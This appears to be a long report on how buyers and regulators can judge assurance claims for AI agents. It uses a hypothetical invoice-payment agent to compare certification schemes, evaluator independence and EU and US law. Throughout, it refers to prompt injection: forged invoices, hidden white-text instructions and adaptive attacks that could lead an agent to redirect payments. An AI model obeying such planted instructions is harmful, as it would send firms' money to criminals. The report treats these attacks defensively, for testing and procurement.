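An assessor's other business with the client can influence it more than the fee for the test. Desai gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design, and so would have to criticise its own work. A tester might also earn $20,000 from the vendor for the test and $400,000 for consulting. The manufacturer should ask what share of the tester's revenue came from the vendor and its sister companies over the past three years, and whether the tester hopes to sell them anything else.

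Some useful work with AI companies is hard to classify. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. If Goodfire helps to repair a model, someone else should assess the repaired version.

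### The evaluators' own ties

Evaluators funded by donations avoid taking their clients' money but may depend on their donors. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators are closely tied to the AI industry through wealthy donors, charitable foundations and staff who move between evaluators and the industry. He mainly criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum.

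The forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, in December 2025. Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has loopholes. He writes that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company being evaluated and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is still writing the report.

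These ties justify questions but do not prove bias, and METR has published findings that were probably unwelcome to AI companies. But an evaluator that declares its own compliance with AEF-1 is assessing itself, in some cases against a standard from an association it belongs to. A buyer should read such a declaration as carefully as a vendor's. OpenAI seems to have considered part of the problem, since the protocols in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

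### Who may publish the findings

In autumn 2026, AI companies and evaluators argued over the publication of evaluators' findings. The debate was mostly about embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access to its systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

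On 18 September the evaluators published their own terms in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 people have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Many signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from more demand for their work. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, and they want companies to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree. They also say that no AI company should own or govern its evaluator and that no payment should depend on the findings. They accept redactions only through a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

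Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make it hard to hold the candid one-on-one conversations with staff that the letter demands.

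Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions. By their own accounts, Anthropic could still block a new evaluator's report, and OpenAI could still decide what counted as confidential.

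In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing.

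| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
| Third | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Starting new evaluators in the first tier gives both sides time to learn to work together. But a reader of a favourable first-tier report can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

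METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much evidence a company can withhold without changing an assessor's conclusions. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

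Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would have increased the risks that worried METR.

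His second argument is plausible for this subject, and the letter's exceptions for intellectual property and public safety would probably have allowed many of the same redactions. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about who decides whether a passage falls under an exception. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide, and that the published report still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. That would be fairer than letting either side decide, although the reviewer, like the evaluator, would need to be independent.

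Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) made a different complaint about OpenAI's November programme. They said it fell far short of the promise by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to set up the programme.

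Publication terms should be much easier to agree on for the invoice agent, because the manufacturer needs the findings more than the public does. The tester can give the manufacturer the full report under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor could have ten working days to point out errors and mark passages for removal from any public version. The tester should keep a list of every change the vendor requests.

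### What happens after a bad report

An evaluator with full editorial control may still hold back criticism if it wants the company to invite it again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit to being cautious for this reason.

METR and Redwood Research were unusually open about this pressure after they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after reporting gaps in the data. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and they stood by their findings. But they said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their decisions on drafting, editing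 and redaction.

They may have been right to worry, since the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting anyone. Still, readers of most reports never find out about such decisions. In its letter, the forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither would guarantee another invitation, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address the pressure to keep future access. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, does address it, because the auditor's next job no longer depends on the last client.

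The manufacturer can write some protection into its contracts. These should require it to pay the tester in full whatever the verdict, and should give the vendor no right to withdraw the test system early. If the agent fails, the same tester should retest it so that the vendor can't look for a more lenient one. The manufacturer should also decide before the test what happens if the agent fails, for instance that it may only draft payments until it passes. Otherwise, the vendor and an impatient manager will probably negotiate the consequences after seeing the result.

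It also helps to ask how many of the tester's past assessments ended in a fail, because a pass is weak evidence if none did.

### Competence and accreditation

An independent assessor may still lack the expertise the job requires. A retired accountant with no ties to the vendor might never think to hide an instruction in white text on a white background. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine internal controls and evidence. She writes that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Anthropic adds that evaluators of its models need to understand how evaluations can go wrong. For the invoice agent, the manufacturer needs someone who can attack language models and someone who knows how a payments department works, and one person will seldom have both skills.

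Buyers can't easily judge such skills, which is why accreditation exists. An accreditation body examines the assessor against an international standard, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories or ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. It reviews the assessor's methods, staff and safeguards for impartiality, watches some of its work, and returns periodically. Assessors pay for this, so a conflict of interest remains. But the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's only national accreditation body, so an assessor who dislikes its decision can't switch to another one in the UK.

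Accreditation covers only specific activities. A laboratory accredited for radio emissions testing can't use that accreditation to vouch for a test of an AI agent with forged invoices. A buyer should therefore ask for the document that lists the accredited activities, because a logo on the assessor's website doesn't show them.

Accreditation also needs a settled method, because without one the accreditation body has little to check the assessor's work against. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which published the UK's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, found in 2025 that the field did not yet have one. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the department found that it was unclear what standards AI assurance should meet and that UKAS did not accredit the existing certifications. A manufacturer that insisted on an accredited tester of AI agents might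 therefore have been unable to find one.

The manufacturer can instead test candidates on a copy of the invoice agent with, say, five deliberate faults, such as a missing approval rule and a filter that ignores scanned pages. A candidate who finds four of them in two days is probably worth hiring, and one who finds only the missing rule probably isn't. The test costs a few days' fees, and it measures the necessary skill more directly than any general credential does.

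### Levels of assurance

Reports from two competent, independent assessors can deserve very different amounts of confidence if one assessor read documents for a week and the other attacked the system for two months. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants audits of the most advanced AI companies to make this difference visible. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, runs the institute, which launched in January 2026. AVERI's founding paper, "Frontier AI Auditing", has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The paper also argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

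The general idea resembles the distinction between limited and reasonable assurance in ISAE 3000. The scale below applies this idea to the invoice agent. Its three rows are only illustrative and are not AVERI's levels.

| What the assessor had | What a good result supports |
|---|---|
| The vendor's documents and an interview with its engineers | The vendor has designed a control that fits the risk |
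| An exact copy of the system, its logs and several weeks for adaptive attacks | The control withstood an attacker of the stated skill |
| The same, plus live logs and a retest after every change | The control is on at this firm and still works |

Grades like these would make it harder for a vendor to buy a document review and advertise it as a thorough test. They would also let a buyer pay for a less thorough assessment where that is enough. The manufacturer might accept a document review for the agent's reminder emails but insist on retests for its payments.

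A vendor might advertise the grade as a mark of safety. An agent could fail badly in the most thorough assessment on the scale, so the grade means little without the findings. Vendors might also cite assessments of something other than the agent. Even the most thorough audit of the company that provides the language model would not show which permissions the manufacturer gave the invoice agent.

### Too few qualified assessors

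The most practical objection to all this is that there aren't enough good assessors, and the UK roadmap supports it. According to ICAEW, the government named the main obstacles as the uncertain quality of assurance, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about AI systems and the speed of change in AI. The compliance software company ISMS.online reports that the sector employed an estimated 12,500 people, but firms struggled to find candidates who combined technical skill with knowledge of law, governance and standards.

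The shortage could easily get worse. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the UK market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and estimated it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to wider AI use came down. That would mean growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Unless the work becomes much more automated, firms would have to recruit at a similar rate, and many recruits would be new to the job.

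The UK government's roadmap considered three ways to raise quality, listed by the newsletter writer wildandempty in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*: recognised credentials for people, certification of assurance methods and accreditation of firms. The government committed to convening a consortium to work towards an AI assurance profession, to a skills framework, and to a fund for new assurance methods. Starting with people makes sense while the methods are still changing, but it is slow. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, has since left office, so buyers shouldn't plan around its commitments.

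Compulsory assessment would increase demand before the supply of assessors catches up, and it might lower the quality of the work. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. But Bauer-Kahan argues in the same article that strong legal requirements can prevent assessments done only for show. Either could be right, depending on whether the law specifies a serious test or just a report.

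When assessors are scarce, it makes sense to use them selectively. Suppose 200 invoice agents are on sale and assessors can properly test 20 a year. All 200 vendors could publish a narrow, signed self-assessment, and the assessors could check 20 at random. Suppose also that a vendor saves $50,000 by skipping the work behind its claim and has a 10% chance of a check that would expose it. Cheating is then profitable unless exposure costs more than $500,000 (50,000/0.1). Lost customers might cost a large vendor that much, but to deter a small one, buyers would need contracts with real penalties or a way to check more often.

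The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for such a scheme. Testing whether forged invoices can redirect its payments requires much less expertise than judging whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. A good security tester working with one of the firm's own accountants should be able to complete a useful first assessment in a few weeks.

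## Reading a certificate for an AI agent

Before the manufacturer hires its own tester, the vendor may send it a certificate, perhaps from a well-known auditor. The certificate is probably genuine, but the manufacturer still has to find out what the auditor examined, because several of the best-known schemes don't test agents.

### Certifying the vendor or certifying the agent

A management-system certificate covers how an organisation works. For the invoice agent's vendor, it would mean an auditor had checked, for instance, who is responsible for assessing AI risks and whether staff follow a set procedure before each release. A product certificate covers one product, such as version 4.2 of the invoice agent, and means that it met stated requirements when somebody examined it.

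A well-organised vendor can still release an agent that pays forged invoices, because good procedures don't guarantee good results. A vendor whose agent resisted every forgery in March may also switch to a new model in April without testing it. A product certificate mainly supports one of the five links between a claim and assurance, the one about whether the control works. A management-system certificate gives some reason to think the vendor will notice if a later change breaks the control. A buyer that lets an agent schedule payments has good reason to want both certificates, though neither shows that the approval rule is switched on at the manufacturer's own site.

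### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. According to ISO's abstract (2023), it sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such a system in any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications".

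An auditor would therefore check whether the vendor has a procedure for testing its agents and whether staff followed it for version 4.2, but would not send the agent a forged invoice. If the procedure called for only ten forgeries from a public collection, and staff ran all ten and filed the results, that might well satisfy the auditor. The vendor also decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so the certificate could leave out the team that builds the invoice agent.

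Nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that certify organisations against the earlier standard. BSI, the British standards body, notes in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that this certification market is new and that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria. Management-system certificates normally last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year, so some certificates still in force began with an audit that predates these requirements. The manufacturer could ask whether the certifier has since adopted them.

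### SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate, though vendors often display it next to their certificates. An accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and gives an opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a stated period, as Fini, a company that sells AI agents, notes in its glossary.

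Such a report on the invoice agent's vendor might show that staff who left between January and June promptly lost access to customers' data. This matters to the manufacturer because the vendor will hold bank details for the manufacturer's suppliers. But SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

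The manufacturer should check which categories a SOC 2 report covers. Security is always included, but "processing integrity", which concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised, is optional. It is the category most relevant to whether the agent pays the right supplier the right amount. The manufacturer should also check which controls the auditor assumed the customer would operate, and name a person responsible for each one, as it would for its own share of a compliance mapping.

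### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, runs STAR for AI, which has two main levels. At Level 1, a vendor fills in a questionnaire about how its service implements CSA's catalogue of AI controls. CSA's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this involves no third-party audit.

A vendor can add a badge called Valid-AI-ted by submitting its answers to an AI system for scoring. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) explains that CSA introduced this scoring in its older cloud scheme because the quality of self-assessments had varied. The scoring probably weeds out blank and evasive answers, but it grades what the vendor wrote, so a well-written false answer could score higher than a clumsy true one. According to THE Journal, CSA members could also submit as often as they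 liked, so a vendor could rewrite its answers until they passed without changing the product.

CSA nonetheless lists "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the things a vendor gets with the badge. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a certification even though no outside auditor has looked at its agent or controls.

Level 2 requires a third party. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* gives four routes, which build on ISO/IEC 27001 (the standard for information security management), ISO/IEC 42001, both together, or SOC 2. On every route, the vendor's questionnaire must also pass the automated scoring. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), a guide released on 26 October, requires the auditor, not the vendor, to submit certificates for the two ISO standards. This should make it harder to list a certificate that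 doesn't exist.

An early Level 2 listing may rest on much less outside auditing than a recent one. When CSA launched the level in November 2025, it combined an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with the scored questionnaire, so the auditor seems to have checked the management system but not CSA's own AI controls. CSA now describes those controls as "implemented and assessed", and the audit firm Coalfire writes that the independent audit checks compliance with all 243 of them.

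Even at Level 2, the auditor mostly checks whether someone else has tested the agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of attacks that independent specialists carried out. The manufacturer should ask to see the same records.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closest to what the manufacturer needs because it applies to an identified agent and includes tests of that agent's behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns it. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding and a plan to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents.

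Outside auditors accredited by AIUC assess the vendor's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews everything and issues the certificate. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* described this arrangement in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The auditor's name can mislead buyers. BSI advertises AIUC-1 certification, but its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page specifies that it performs only the operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies and processes. The same page mentions BSI's three accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001, which don't extend to AIUC-1.

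The July 2026 release of the standard requires outside experts to test an agent's use of tools at least every three months. They check whether the agent takes unauthorised actions, reaches restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope. Testing against hostile inputs, including prompt injection, is also quarterly. The controls audit is annual, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test as well as the certificate.

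AIUC divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". The "shoulds" for tool use include restricting the agent to approved functions, capping its transactions and logging its calls. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a "may", which AIUC elsewhere calls supplemental. The invoice agent could therefore probably earn the certificate while scheduling payments to new bank accounts that no clerk has approved. A unique identity for each agent and permissions that last only as long as a subtask are also "mays", although both resemble principles that NIST published in October.

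The requirement for testing tool calls sets no maximum failure rate, so the manufacturer has to ask how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. Sensiba, a firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, writes that an agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. Suppose the testers used 3,000 prompts and divided them equally among five kinds of failure, so that 600 concerned unsafe tool calls. If none of the 600 succeeded, the rule of three implies that the failure rate on attacks of the same kind could still be as high as 0.5%. The result would put no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who adapts.

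AIUC also helps vendors pass. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says on its website that the process typically takes four to eight weeks and begins with AIUC's team looking for gaps in the vendor's evidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC then works with the vendor to close the gaps before running the technical tests. Schellman's chief executive has warned about firms that review controls they helped to design, and AIUC seems to do this when it runs the tests.

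This arrangement can lead vendors to improve their agents before they are certified. But if most vendors that start the process eventually pass, the certificate does little to distinguish between those whose controls were strong at the start and those that fixed just enough to pass. The list of what failed in the first round would be more informative, and the manufacturer should ask for it.

Ada, which makes customer-service agents, holds an early certificate, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025). The entry shares a registry with the STAR listings, so "listed in the STAR Registry" can refer to an unaudited questionnaire, a third-party audit or another company's certificate. Tests designed for customer service would partly suit the invoice agent, because both kinds of agent read messages from strangers, but they would be less likely to include a scanned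 invoice with altered bank details.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | How often | Does anyone test the agent? | What it leaves out for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The vendor's management of AI | A certification body, which should follow ISO/IEC 42006 | Normally every three years, with yearly surveillance | Not as part of the audit | Whether the agent obeys forged invoices |
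| SOC 2 Type II | The vendor's controls over a stated period | An accountant | Usually every year | No | Prompt injection, and often the accuracy of processing |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The vendor's answers to a questionnaire | The vendor, with optional scoring by software | When the vendor submits or updates its answers | No | Any outside check of whether the answers are true |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | A management system or service controls, plus CSA's AI controls | A certification body or an accountant | Depends on the underlying audit | The auditor looks for records of other people's tests | A required attack on this agent by the auditor |
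| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of an identified agent | An accredited auditor for the controls, AIUC for the tests | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | Yes | Compulsory human approval, a published failure limit and the manufacturer's own settings |

### A scope statement that misses the agent

Suppose the vendor sends a product certificate with this scope: "The company's AI agent for invoice processing, including invoice capture, supplier correspondence and payment preparation, in its standard cloud environment." The manufacturer wants an agent that reads invoices, emails suppliers and schedules payments, and the certificate seems to cover all three tasks.

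The most important word is "preparation", because in the certified version the agent only drafts payments and a clerk releases them. The manufacturer's agent schedules payments itself, through an extra connector to the firm's banking software. The testers had no such connector, so the worst failure they could have recorded was a bad draft. Nobody tested whether the agent would schedule a payment to a criminal, which is the failure the manufacturer fears most.

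A second difference is between the "standard cloud environment" and the manufacturer's own set-up. In the vendor's standard set-up, a rule holds any payment to a new bank account, but the manufacturer's connector bypasses that rule unless someone configures it again. The statement also gives no version number. The testers examined version 4.0 in March, but the manufacturer will run version 4.2 on a newer model.

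The statement is entirely true, and an auditor would have had no reason to object to it. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which product to submit and how much of its tools, data flows and surroundings the audit covers. The manufacturer can protect itself by asking for a fuller description. AIUC's own submission lists what an assessment's boundary may need to include, such as model versions, tools, permissions, approval points and financial limits.

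A better scope statement would be "Invoice agent version 4.2, on the named model version, with permission to read the accounts mailbox and supplier records and to schedule payments of up to $5,000 through the banking connector, with the approval rule for new accounts switched on." The manufacturer could compare this with its own settings item by item. Each difference would need a new test or a written reason why it doesn't matter.

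### Private schemes and public standards

The main advantage of a private scheme is that it can be updated quickly. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and the July release covers details such as unauthorised changes to the tools an agent reaches over MCP. ISO/IEC 42001 still has its text from December 2023. The Slovenian standards body published the European edition in May 2026, and its title still refers to the 2023 version (SIST, 2026). Slow revision does much more harm to a list of attacks on agents than to a management standard.

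Frequent revision of the requirements makes certificates harder to compare, because two agents certified six months apart may have met different versions. A buyer should ask which version the assessor used.

The private scheme is also easier to read because AIUC publishes its requirements and change history online, while ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006 alone. However, national standards bodies have a say in ISO's texts, and accreditation bodies supervise the firms that certify against them. AIUC writes its own standard and accredits its own auditors, so a buyer who thinks a certificate was undeserved has no obvious outside body to complain to.

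AIUC also sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's criticism that this creates conflicts of interest at every step, because AIUC earns more from each additional certificate and policy. AIUC's founders reply that the company would directly bear losses on certified agents, which gives it a reason to test them properly.

The founders' argument is somewhat persuasive, because few other assessors lose money when a product they passed turns out to be bad. But its strength depends on who pays for the losses. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports the company's claim that its policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers". If those insurers bear most of each loss, AIUC has less incentive to assess agents carefully than the founders suggest. It has even less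 incentive when a certified agent carries no AIUC policy.

The insurance also might not protect the manufacturer. Coverager describes it as cover for AI companies, so that they can protect their customers. Before relying on it, the manufacturer would need to read the policy to find out whether it pays when an agent sends a customer's money to a criminal.

AIUC acknowledges some of these limits in its submission. It discloses its commercial interest and says that certification should not be equated with assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to its own scheme because AIUC runs the technical tests, so an attack that its testers overlook could work against every agent it certifies.

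The AIUC-1 test results are probably the most useful evidence the manufacturer can get from any of these schemes, provided that the scope matches and the vendor shares the full report. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a good SOC 2 report would be a useful addition. A Level 1 listing adds little to the vendor's own mapping.

### Whether certified agents fail less often

There seems to be no published evidence that certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. AIUC had an obvious reason to cite such evidence in its submission but cited none, and it declined to submit a case study when the Financial Stability Board asked for more. Certification may still have an effect, since AIUC-1 only launched in 2025 and a difference in failures would take time to appear.

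A study of whether certification reduces incidents would also need many agents. Suppose 10% of uncertified agents have a serious incident in a year and certification halves that to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

A simple comparison of failure rates between certified and uncertified agents could mislead researchers. Careful vendors may be more likely to seek certification, in which case their agents would have failed less often anyway. Certified vendors may also keep better logs and so report more of their failures, which would make certification look useless or even harmful. Researchers could partly avoid both problems by following the same agents before and after certification, with an outsider counting incidents the same way throughout.

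Such a count needs an agreed definition of an incident. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common minimum classification of incidents and near misses, which would record the cause, the consequence, the affected set-up and the control that limited the loss. If vendors and insurers used this classification and published the totals, buyers could begin to see which certificates go with fewer losses. AIUC could start by publishing how many certified agents it insures and how many of them have led to a payout.

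## How regulators can evaluate a claim of compliance

A regulator can act only if the law gives it grounds, so it has to start with the legal status of the claim. The OWASP list, for example, is not law in the European Union or the United States, so a vendor that ignores all ten risks breaks no rule about the list itself. But if that vendor advertises "10 of 10 OWASP risks covered", the advertisement might break the law on misleading claims.

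### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight only to "high-risk" systems. It has no separate category for agents, so whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers uses such as hiring and managing workers, judging creditworthiness, marking exams and policing. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I.

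Neither annex lists paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk, even though it could cost a firm more than a bad hiring tool would. The high-risk rules mainly protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, rather than a manufacturer's finances.

The manufacturer could change this by having the agent record how quickly each clerk approves payments and rank the clerks for bonuses. Evaluating workers is an Annex III use, and because the manufacturer changed the agent's purpose, Article 25 gives it the duties of a provider. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, if the provider documents its reasoning. But it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking clerks by performance is profiling.

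The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. If a vendor claims today that its invoice agent is "fully compliant with the EU AI Act", a regulator should therefore ask which duties the vendor means.

### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. Under the first procedure, internal control (Annex VI), the provider assesses its own system alone. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the AI system meets them too, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the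 documents for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

Under the second procedure (Annex VII), a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. A notified body is an assessor that a member state has approved for this work and reported to the European Commission. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. It also audits the provider periodically, and its certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before it must be renewed.

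| Agent | Status | Who assesses it under the Act | Duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a company's suppliers | Probably not high-risk | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk, Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Identifies people at a distance by their faces | High-risk, Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
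| Controls a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk, Annex I | Normally a notified body, under the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act leaves most providers of Annex III systems to assess themselves, including those whose agents reject job applicants. In the preamble, legislators explained that they limited outside assessment at first because certifiers have experience with product safety, while AI systems unrelated to products pose different kinds of risk.

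This form of self-assessment still differs a lot from a vendor's OWASP table, because the requirements are binding and authorities can demand the file. A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It also has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, roughly a change it did not originally plan for that affects compliance or the system's purpose. A vendor that moves its hiring agent to a new model might have to repeat the assessment for this reason.

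The language model inside an agent comes under separate rules. NPR reports that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. A vendor therefore can't assume that anyone independent has assessed the model it builds on.

### What a harmonised standard adds

Under Article 40, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. An authority must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless it has evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only after the Commission has requested the standard, one of the European standards bodies has adopted it, and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. It is also limited to what the standard covers, so a vendor that follows a standard on quality management gets no presumption about how well its agent resists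 attacks.

OWASP's list has gone through none of these steps. Publishing its reference in the Official Journal wouldn't help much, because the list names risks and sets no requirements that an authority could presume anyone has met. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, but even its European edition gives no presumption of conformity unless the Commission publishes its reference. A regulator can check the Official Journal for that reference in a few minutes.

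A provider may still use the OWASP list in its technical documentation. If it has not applied harmonised standards, it must describe how it met the requirements by other means, and a good mapping to the list could help explain how it identified likely attacks. An authority could also cite the list against a provider, asking why it did nothing about goal hijacking when a well-known list puts that risk first. In both cases, the authority can decide how much weight to give the mapping, as with any other evidence.

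### Deceptive and unsubstantiated claims

In the United States, a false claim about an AI agent can violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in most industries. Under the Commission's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers and matters to their decision. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

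If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. For example, a vendor may have privately defined "covered" as "we have at least one relevant control", but a finance director could reasonably think it means that the product stops the attack.

A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. How much evidence it needs depends on factors such as the harm if the claim is false and the cost of testing it. A vendor that claims "no forged invoice has ever fooled our agent" without having tested any breaks this rule even if the claim is true.

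In a 2025 case, the FTC challenged Workado's claim that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. In the settlement, Workado agreed to make no further claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and to keep that evidence. An invoice agent's vendor could make the same mistake by testing only typed invoices and then advertising protection for all invoices.

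Certifiers can also break this law. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals for websites, had told the public it rechecked every company annually but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. A company that advertises quarterly tests of the agents it certifies, then skips some of them, could face a similar case.

The main weakness of Section 5 of the FTC Act is that the FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. Fines of more than $50,000 per violation mostly come later, if the company breaks an order. A cynical vendor could therefore expect its first false claim to cost it little.

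State attorneys general can sometimes do more under their own laws. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026). The case may show how far courts will go in holding a company to its public statements about safety.

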